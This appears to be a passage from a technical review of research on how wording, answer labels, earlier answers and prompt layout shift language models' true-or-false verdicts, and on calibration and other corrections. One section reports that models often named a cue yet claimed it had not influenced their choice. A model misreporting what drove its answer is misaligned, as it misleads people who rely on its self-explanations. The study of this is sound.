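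Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. The total moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word effect persisted. Luna's total hardly changed as reasoning increased, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. The reasoning setting did not reliably indicate how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls.

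Because these effects are differences between probabilities, they shrink when a model is confident, just as flip counts do. Huang corrected for this by fitting

log-odds = (stance ± f) / s

where f is how far the question's form moves the model and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance does. With f = 0.1 and s = 0.1, a stance of 0.05 gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38 for the two forms. At a stance of 0.8, both exceed 0.999. The fit showed that GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning really was insensitive to the answer word, since 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it and f was still only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash also had small effects, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fit suggested sizeable pulls that its confidence had hidden.

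The final test removed the answer options. The models wrote what they would do in their own words, and judge models from two different families classified each reply. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and disagreed only about whether a reply made a choice. The results correlated strongly with the ratings, with a median of 0.87 across dilemmas. This is good evidence that free text can avoid bias toward a particular word or label, though it requires a second model to classify the answers.

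The study is less precise than its number of calls suggests. Each main estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas, because some models refused the two about a vet. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which had the largest total effect, only 43% of the matched sets were complete, and the verdict estimate covers 11 dilemmas. After a stricter statistical correction, the question's form still had at least one significant effect in 20 of the 23 configurations. The dilemmas are moral questions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to factual claims.

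### Two accounts of why small edits matter

Two papers from 2026 try to explain this sensitivity through the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network. An edit to the wording changes the state from h₀ to h₁, which changes the probabilities.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the slope g, which gives the rate at which a token's log-probability changes as the state moves in each direction. For a small movement,

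ln P(t | h₁) − ln P(t | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The change can't exceed the length of g times the distance between the states, as long as the approximation holds. If a model brings equivalent prompts close together, this limit is near zero and their probabilities are almost equal. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The length of g shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

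They tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The main data were 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, in 12 prompt templates. Within each family, models with a higher limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Typing errors moved the state further than paraphrases did.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high limit doesn't guarantee a large change, since the state can move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The formula also assumes a small movement, and a distance of 70 may be too large for it. Liu and Chu did show that forcing the two states to match at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity, though some reduction is expected when the later layers receive more similar input. They also found that the template explained more of the variation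 in the logits than the question did in nine of the eleven models. This may not affect a true-or-false verdict, because a template that raises the logits of "True" and "False" equally leaves m unchanged.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, consider only the last step, in which the model multiplies its final hidden state by a vector w for each token to get the logits. They ask how far the state can move before the probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε, and derive the bound

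δ = ε / √(Σ P(i)² × |w(i) − w̄|²)

where w̄ is the average of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. A larger δ means a more stable prediction. If "True" and "False" hold all the probability, this becomes

δ = ε / (√2 × P(True) × P(False) × |w(True) − w(False)|)

The bound is about 38 times larger at a P(True) of 0.993 than at 0.5. But it limits how much the probabilities change, not whether the verdict flips. At an exact tie, the slightest movement can flip the verdict, even though δ is above zero. The derivation also assumes small movements, while Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, a very large change in probability. They use the bound only to compare prompts, and the choice of ε doesn't affect that comparison.

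For a true-or-false verdict, the same description of the last step gives an exact distance. The log-odds are (w(True) − w(False)) · h, so the shortest movement that brings the two answers level is

|m| / |w(True) − w(False)|

For a given model and pair of tokens, the distance to a tie, where the answer flips, is proportional to the margin. If the two tokens' vectors are 2 apart, a margin of 1 puts the tie at a distance of 0.5, and a margin of 5 puts it at 2.5. This assumes one spelling per answer.

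Liu and colleagues tested their bound mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with how widely the probability was spread over different tokens, and at −0.40 with the logit margin between the top two tokens. Across 360 prompts that the model answered confidently, its correlation with the margin was 0.62. True-or-false questions with clear answers are more like the second group, so the bound and the margin should broadly agree on them. Liu and colleagues also report that prompts chosen for a high bound kept more of their accuracy under small edits, but they describe the table of those results as illustrative, so it is weak evidence.

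A stable prediction can still be wrong. When Liu and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to one school maths problem, the bound rose from 8.2 to 47.0, but accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

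## Which changes of wording move true-or-false answers

Researchers have measured the effects of changing only the letters that stand for the answers in a true-or-false prompt, and of rewriting the whole claim. Most recorded only the model's answers, not its token probabilities, so the effect sizes they report depend partly on how often the model gave "true" and "false" similar probabilities.

### Answer labels

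When Plaud and colleagues swapped the letters A and B, the probability of the same answer changed. The average changes also give a lower limit for the shifts in log-odds:

| Model | Average change in probability (percentage points) | Average shift in log-odds, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 | 0.16 |

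The right-hand column follows from the middle one. P(True) changes fastest when true and false are equally likely, and there a small increase in the log-odds, m, raises P(True) by a quarter as much. The average shift in log-odds must therefore be at least four times the average change in probability. A downward shift of 0.93 would lower a P(True) of 0.70 to 0.48, changing the answer from true to false.

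Qwen's true shift may be much larger than this minimum, because its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, where even a large shift barely changes them. Qwen may be as sensitive to the letters as Llama but have larger margins.

The swap also changed the order of the options, since A always came first. The figures therefore combine a preference for a letter with a preference for a position. Separating them would require prompts that list B before A. Few people would write such prompts, so the combined effect is more useful in practice.

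The answer options can be words instead of letters, but the choice of words may matter too. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) proposed asking for "Yes" or "No" and then for "True" or "False", because a consistent model should give matching answers. One reason they might differ is that people also say "yes" to agree with someone.

### A pull towards "yes" or "no"

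People tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the facts, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence bias. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They used two sets of about 2,100 questions, each with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. One set tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context before each question, for example saying that Chao is making Yan's job easier and then asking whether Chao is helping Yan.

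Bhatt and Ivanova added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, but they calculated their bias score from counts of answers. The score is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, so 0 means equal numbers of each and 1 means every answer was "yes".

Whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" depended on the model family, the questions and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on general knowledge, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. A bias measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to the bias on another. With an instruction and two examples added to the prompt, the MPT models leaned towards "no" on general knowledge instead of "yes". Models from the same family leaned the same way on a given question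 set and prompt.

The models didn't consistently lean towards "yes", so Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human bias towards "yes" is mainly social. Another theory is that people say "yes" because it is the more common answer in the language they hear. If that were the reason, language models should lean towards "yes" too, because they learn from text.

They also tested whether each model had a fixed preference for the more common word. They measured the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the very start of a text, before any question, and subtracted them from the log-probabilities after the question. If a fixed preference caused the bias, the subtraction should have removed it. The subtraction reversed the average bias in three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, and removed only 56% of it in the fourth. This counts against a simple word-frequency explanation, though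 not decisively, because how often a text begins with "Yes" may have little to do with how often "yes" follows a question.

Pretraining probably still plays some part. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models on yes-or-no questions reworded in four ways. Their analysis suggests that some of the resulting tendencies already exist in models that have only been pretrained.

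### Negation and opposites

One of those four kinds replaces a word with its antonym, which should reverse the answer. Takayama and colleagues found many models particularly vulnerable to it. But whether an inconsistency is an error depends on the pair of words. "Is 51 prime?" and "Is 51 composite?" must get opposite answers, but "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the soup cold?" can both get "no" if the soup is lukewarm. A test of factual claims should use pairs that leave no middle ground.

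*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared nine versions of each of its questions about the ordinary meaning of words, which courts consider when they interpret legal texts. Every model gave inconsistent judgements, even when a version only reversed the order of the answer choices or added a negation word. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave judgements on the plain yes-or-no question that differed greatly from its judgements on each of the other versions.

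When a question contains a negation, "no" can become the agreeable answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards agreement. One prompt proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees, and another asks whether it disagrees. A model biased towards the word will tend to answer "yes" to both, while one biased towards agreement will tend to answer "yes" and then "no". A model that would choose the proposed answer anyway would also answer "yes" and then "no", so the design includes a neutral question that asks the model to choose between the two options.

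A fifth version asks "don't you agree", which the paper treats as ambiguous. That seems right, so the phrase is a bad choice for any prompt whose answer matters. Huang's follow-up on GPT-5.6 Luna showed that how a question is reversed can also create an apparent bias.

### Tag questions and certainty

Takayama and colleagues also reworded questions to include phrases that seek agreement, and many models became more likely to answer "Yes". Two larger comparisons suggest that the effect depends on how certain the user sounds.

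*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a test with 20 decisions between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The test compares how often a model says "yes" to a neutral question and to a sentence ending in a tag, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?". It does this for both options, so a preference for one of them cancels out. Across 45 models, the effect of "right?" ranged from a 32-percentage-point decrease in agreement to a 32-point increase, relative to the neutral question. The tag "maybe?" increased agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average.

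*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared the same two tags in 106 models. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of them, by 27.3 points on average. In 35 models, "right?" significantly reduced agreement compared with the neutral question, and "maybe?" raised it by 14.1 points.

Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the tag can change the claim. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" may sound like a request to confirm that Luna is good enough, which is easier to accept than that Luna is better. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* included a version that asks from the start whether Luna is good enough, comparing "Should I go with Luna?" with "I should go with Luna, maybe?". The gap between the tags narrowed to 20.6 points, but 103 models still agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". In this version, "right?" lowered agreement by 17.0 points compared with the neutral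 question, which accounts for most of the gap.

Both comparisons recorded only verdicts, on questions with no correct answer. The same tags would probably flip far fewer answers about settled facts.

Putting "I believe that" before a claim is riskier than adding a tag, because it can change what the verdict refers to. If the prompt is "I believe that the Sun orbits the Earth. True or false?", a model could correctly answer "False" about the Sun or "True" about the speaker's belief. If the user's opinion has to appear in the prompt, it should go in a separate sentence, followed by a question that repeats the claim. Any remaining shift in the answer then comes from the opinion rather than the ambiguity.

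### Surface edits, persuasion and point of view

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares how different kinds of edit to the same material affect models' moral judgements. It uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. The study recorded about 129,000 verdicts but no token probabilities.

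Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote three kinds of edit. Surface edits removed a sentence, or added or changed an irrelevant detail. Persuasion edits added a cue such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Point-of-view edits retold the whole story in the first or third person without the forum's usual language. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. Its second column shows the share of unedited posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

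| Model | Runs not unanimous | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

From these figures, van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise. But the second column overstates the noise because it counts a post as inconsistent even if only one run in three disagrees. A single run on such a post would differ from the usual verdict only about a third of the time. The noise in a single run could therefore be as low as about 3%, and surface edits may well have a small effect beyond it.

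The point-of-view effect is clearly larger than the noise, but perspective explains only part of it. The original posts were already in the first person, yet retelling them in the first person changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for retelling them in the third person. Most of the effect could come from rewriting the whole text or from removing the forum's language. A paraphrase of similar size that kept that language would help separate these causes.

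Persuasion cues can also add evidence, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a narrator who admits to having reacted this way before gives the model a reason to assign more blame. The cue about other people's disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

Adding a confident self-defence, "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the self-defence replaced his closing question. This resembles the resistance to "right?", although the man's confidence might also count as evidence about his attitude.

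The models' uncertainty helped to predict which verdicts would change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts repeatedly and measured how much the verdicts varied. The correlation between this variation and later flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across models. Verdicts were much more likely to change when a model had blamed nobody or everybody than when it had blamed only the other person.

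According to the study, the layout of the prompt has the largest effect of all. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. But these figures come from a sample with equal numbers of each of four verdicts, which contains many more fragile cases than the full collection, so they can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits. The differences between models are easier to interpret. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

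*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports paired tests on five model families and three sets of questions, in which short cues changed how often a model chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In two of the question sets, about 40% of the cases that looked balanced without a cue were easier to move in one direction than the other. For instance, a model might choose option A half the time without a cue, 70% of the time with a cue for A, and 45% of the time with a cue for B, a difference that would be missed without testing both cues.

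The models often identified a cue but reported that it had not affected their choice. This happened in 78% of the trials in which a cue had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Asking a model whether a hint influenced its answer therefore can't replace running the prompt without the hint.

### An earlier answer in the conversation

A model's previous answer is also part of its input, and it can influence the next one even when the prompt doesn't ask for consistency. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two different questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and then measured the log-odds of "Yes" for the second question. The two conversations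 differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any shift.

The test used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Changing the first answer moved the probability of the second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. These averages understate the shifts in log-odds, because about two thirds of the instruction-tuned models' second answers had a probability of at least 0.99 when the second question was asked alone.

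The shift was often away from the first answer. The next table shows how often a first "Yes" or "True" made the same answer more likely for the second question. The first two columns are for prompts to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and the third is for a prompt to be a helpful assistant.

| Model | Survey, Yes or No | Survey, True or False | Assistant, Yes or No |
|---|---|---|---|
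| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 12% | 18% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48% | 33% | 46% |

Some opposite shifts are reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable. But the meaning of the questions can't fully explain them, because the Qwen3 model went from 12% to 81% on the same questions when only the system prompt changed.

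Armstrong traced the effect to a pattern in the models' internal activations that is much the same across topics. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model. The direction of the shift depended mainly on how the pattern affected the answer to the second question, which explains why a first "Yes" could raise one answer and lower another.

Armstrong supplied the first answers instead of using the models' own, and the models answered without reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary conversations. Judging each claim in a new conversation is still the safest approach. If several claims have to share a conversation, running them in different orders will show how much the earlier verdicts affect the later ones.

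### Newer models and reasoning models

Newer models resist requests for agreement more than older ones, according to *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. Their answers still depend on the wording, though. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked the neutral question, and 14 points more often when the user added "maybe?". A model that opposes a confident user is reacting to the tag just as much as one that gives in. The gap between the two tags appeared in both old and new models, and its correlation with release order ranged from 0.02 to 0.42 depending on the version of the question.

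Training after pretraining reduces some effects of wording and changes others. Bhatt and Ivanova found that the instruction-tuned versions of eight base models were less biased towards "yes" or "no" than the base models, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average. On a set of 2,100 questions, 0.17 corresponds to about 180 answers. Takayama and colleagues report that later training doesn't fully remove the effects of wording. In Armstrong's three comparisons, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 63% to 93% of question pairs in the base models, but only 44% to 52% in the tuned versions. Tuning reduced the tendency to repeat an answer, but the second answer still depended on the first.

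The evidence on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording is mixed. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training and reasoning design matter more than size, but five models that differ in many ways are too few to establish this, and Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't a dedicated reasoning model. The "Neither" option also complicates the comparison, since a model that always chose it would be perfectly stable.

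Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less benefit from reasoning. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample used for the layout tests. The ordinary models changed between 22% and 28% of theirs when the layout changed but the answer options stayed the same.

The models' verdicts were less stable on cases where they rechecked a conclusion during their reasoning. When they rechecked a case under all three prompt layouts, their verdicts agreed across layouts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. This is probably because difficult cases prompt more rechecking, so the difference doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

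Some of the disagreement between studies may come from treating all wording effects as one. In the direction-flipped tests, reasoning weakened the effect of cues that applied social pressure, such as a user's preference or an emotional appeal. On two of the three sets of questions, it sharply increased the influence of example answers in the prompt. Someone who turns reasoning on to reduce the effect of a user's opinion should therefore also retest the effect of the examples.

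## Correcting or steering a verdict

A user can change a verdict by rewriting the claim, adjusting the log-odds or adding examples to the prompt. Such a change may make the model better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, or it may only make the model answer "True" more often. The user has to test the change on both true and false claims to find out which.

### Better judgement or more agreement

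The hit rate H is the share of true claims that the model calls True. The false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims that it calls True. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, (H + 1 − F) / 2. These invented figures show how two edits might affect a prompt's results on 100 true and 100 false claims:

| Prompt | H | F | True verdicts | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
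|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.75 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Edit A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 140 | 0.70 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Edit B | 0.88 | 0.20 | 108 | 0.84 | 2.02 | −0.17 |

Edit A corrects ten verdicts on true claims but makes twenty correct verdicts on false claims incorrect. A test on true claims alone would show accuracy rising from 80% to 90%.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates true claims from false ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence it needs before it says "True". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

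d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A negative criterion, c, means the model leans towards "True". Edit A mainly lowers the criterion, while Edit B raises sensitivity and leaves the criterion almost unchanged.

A lower threshold could explain the whole of the small drop in d′ under Edit A, even if the model separates the claims as well as before. The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false claims, so that moving the threshold changes z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, leaving d′ unchanged. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models' confidence in their trivia answers. In all 42 conditions, z(H) changed less than z(F), by a factor of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The factor under Edit A is 0.84, which is within that range.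 The AUROC of the log-odds can settle the question because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Whether lowering a model's criterion helps depends on where that criterion was to begin with. Dong and colleagues asked models whether a situation called for an action, such as using a tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it on most examples. When Dong and colleagues trained models to act more readily, accuracy rose for those that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had already acted too often.

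A measured criterion can also include a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of them, including three Qwen3.5 models, the apparent reluctance to act came almost entirely from a preference for "No". The other twelve remained reluctant under both wordings. A true-or-false test therefore needs both wordings of the question before anyone adjusts the criterion.

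### Clarifying the claim

The first step is to remove any ambiguity from the claim. "Mauna Kea is taller than Mount Everest" is true if we measure each mountain from its base and false if we measure from sea level. Log-odds near zero may result from this ambiguity, even if the model has learned both heights. The log-odds should fall well below zero if the claim specifies height above sea level, and rise above zero if it specifies height from base to summit.

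This method takes one rewrite and one run for each reading. Unlike the other interventions, it changes the question, so it can produce either verdict. It fails if the user picks the reading that gives the answer they want. The user should choose the reading from the claim's original context, before running the model on either version.

### Averaging over a wording set

If the meaning is clear but the verdict still depends on the phrasing, the user can average the log-odds over k equivalent wordings:

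m̄ = (m(1) + m(2) + … + m(k)) / k

Suppose five wordings give 0.6, −0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.1. The mean is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.24. The model leans slightly towards "True", but another five wordings could easily reverse that.

Averaging over k wordings requires k runs per claim. It reduces effects that differ between wordings, but it can't remove a bias toward one answer that they all share. One extreme value can also dominate the mean, in which case the median is safer.

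The wordings should differ in layout as well as vocabulary, because the order of the options alone can greatly change a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the options in one order and for 0% in the other. Laubrock averaged the log-odds over both orders to cancel this effect.

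He also compared six base models with their post-trained versions on three collections of texts, using three prompts. Post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.29 on average, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and collection showed a decrease under every prompt, so testing one model with one prompt could have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Subtracting the response to an empty input

A lean shared by all the wordings calls for a correction to the log-odds themselves. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed measuring it by replacing the item with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They called the method contextual calibration. Its general form is

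q = softmax(Wp + b)

where p holds the original answer probabilities. They set b to zero and made W a diagonal matrix that divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. The model's answer is then the one with the largest result. With two answers, this amounts to a subtraction:

m(corrected) = m − m(empty)

In an example from "Calibrate Before Use", GPT-3 had to label film reviews as positive or negative, and it gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, which is a log-odds of 0.48. "N/A" expresses no sentiment, so the correction treats this 0.48 as bias and subtracts it from the log-odds of each review. A review with a 58% probability of being positive has a log-odds of 0.32. The correction lowers it to −0.16, which changes the verdict to negative.

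Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs with no content: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the gains were often much smaller in the largest model. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9% in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and from 93.6% to 94.3% in the 175-billion-parameter one. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is closer to answering true-or-false questions. On that task, the larger model's accuracy rose by 1.7 points with four examples and fell by 0.7 points with eight.

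The method needs only one extra call for each order of the labels, according to *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), and the result can be reused for every item under the same prompt. However, an empty input may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a prompt that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, models favoured "entailment", perhaps because the two strings matched. In a true-or-false prompt, "N/A" could make "False" more likely because it isn't a claim.

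Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds of the items being judged, so it doesn't need empty inputs. But if 90 of 100 claims are true, a high average is appropriate, and subtracting it could turn many correct "True" verdicts into "False".

### Fitting a threshold on labelled claims

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses contextual calibration, batch calibration and several related methods as a single rule, which chooses the positive answer if its log-odds exceed a reference point. The methods differ only in how they set that point. A user with labelled claims can use them to set the point directly.

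Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, took a sample with equal numbers of each correct answer and subtracted each answer's average log-probability in that sample. For yes-or-no questions, this puts the threshold at the sample's average log-odds. About 100 labelled questions were enough for a stable correction. They compared the three methods on two Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four sets of yes-or-no questions, the results were:

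| Model | Uncorrected accuracy | Gain, empty input | Gain, batch average | Gain, labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.5% | 9.3 points | 13.3 points | 14.0 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |

The instruction-tuned model gained little because it had less bias to remove. The evaluation sets also contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, which suits batch calibration.

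*TriCalRAG* (2026) reports weaker results on a different binary task, deciding whether lines from a computer log show an anomaly. It counts a setting as one-sided if the model labels fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases as anomalies, when the correct share is 50%. Before correction, 11 of 24 settings were one-sided, compared with 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration. Contextual calibration also made two previously balanced settings one-sided.

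Both comparisons used models from 2024, so they don't show how much these corrections help the latest models. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction also reduced bias in Gemma 3, from 2025, without lowering its overall accuracy.

The best threshold can be far from 0.5. For one of Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompts, GPT-3 was 94% accurate when it called a review positive only if the probability of "Positive" was above 0.68. That threshold is a log-odds of 0.75, so a logit bias of −0.75 on "Positive" would give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold can also depend on which error is worse. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the user should accept a claim only when a calibrated P(True) is at least 0.8.

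The effect of telling the model how common each answer is is less predictable. Laubrock changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16 = 2.77. Base models shifted by less than this, and most post-trained models by more. A user who knows the shares can adjust more accurately by adding the corresponding shift to calibrated log-odds.

Like the calibration corrections that Kim and Kang tested, a fitted threshold rarely carries over to a new setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original correction's benefit in both bias and accuracy. The success rate was only 10% for transfers to another prompt, 10% for transfers to another model and 22% for transfers to another question set.

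Moving the threshold also can't improve the order in which the model ranks claims. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) makes this objection to methods that correct only a model's general preference for an answer. In Laubrock's tests, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a sensitivity of −1.01 on newspaper texts. This means that in about three quarters of the pairs of one human and one AI text, the model gave the human text the higher log-odds of "AI". Subtracting a constant from all the log-odds would leave every one of those pairs in the wrong order. (Temperature scaling doesn't help here either, since it changes confidence but not verdicts.)

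### Adding worked examples

Worked examples can change the ranking because they show the model which features go with which answer. Laubrock put 2, 8 or 16 labelled texts before each question. Two examples hardly helped, but 16 reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 model settings on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, sensitivity on chat messages rose from −0.21 to 0.48. In the post-trained version it rose from −0.72 to −0.27, so the model still ranked the texts the wrong way round.

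The examples can also bias the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the prompt or close to its end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With one example of each, reversing their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. GPT-3 is an old model, but it is easy to guard against this bias by using equal numbers of each answer and averaging over several sets of examples that end with different answers. Laubrock did this with four sets.

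*TriCalRAG* found that examples similar to the item prevent one-sided answers better than a fixed set does. Answers were one-sided in 6 of 8 settings with two fixed examples, but in none with the three most similar labelled cases from a database. In a single run, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one-sided answers on three of four datasets without examples and on none with retrieved ones. The extra text raised the cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 cases.

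Computer logs are repetitive, so some of the retrieved cases may have been near-copies of the one being judged. For factual claims, a retrieved example that states the same fact would give the model the answer. That may be useful in practice, but it no longer tests the model's own judgement.

### Suppressing a distracting word

Once deletion tests have pointed to an irrelevant word, the user can leave it out of the prompt. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, automated a version of this for answers with written reasoning:

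1. The model answers the question.
2. The software deletes each prompt word in turn and measures how much the average log-probability of that answer's tokens changes.
3. Starting with the most influential word, the model judges whether its answer depends on the word. The search stops at the first word it considers irrelevant.
4. The software sets to zero the stored vectors through which later tokens read that word, and the model answers again.

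The word stays in the prompt, but the model can't draw on it directly for the new answer. Suppressing words this way raised Qwen 3.5 4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.3% to 81.2%. Among the questions where the software suppressed a word, 13.5% of answers went from wrong to right, about three times the 4.6% that went from right to wrong. In total, 23.0% of answers changed, so the remaining 4.9% must have gone from one wrong answer to another.

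The model's judgement of relevance is essential. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential word without checking whether the model considered it irrelevant, accuracy fell to 44.2%, probably because the word was often a number needed for the calculation. Accuracy was 75.6% when they suppressed a random word that the model considered irrelevant, excluding the most influential one.

There is less reason to expect such gains on factual verdicts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the four models gained 0.1 to 0.7 points. When Jiang and colleagues regenerated the answers with random sampling, accuracy typically varied by about a point between runs, so these gains could be noise. They didn't test one-word verdicts without reasoning.

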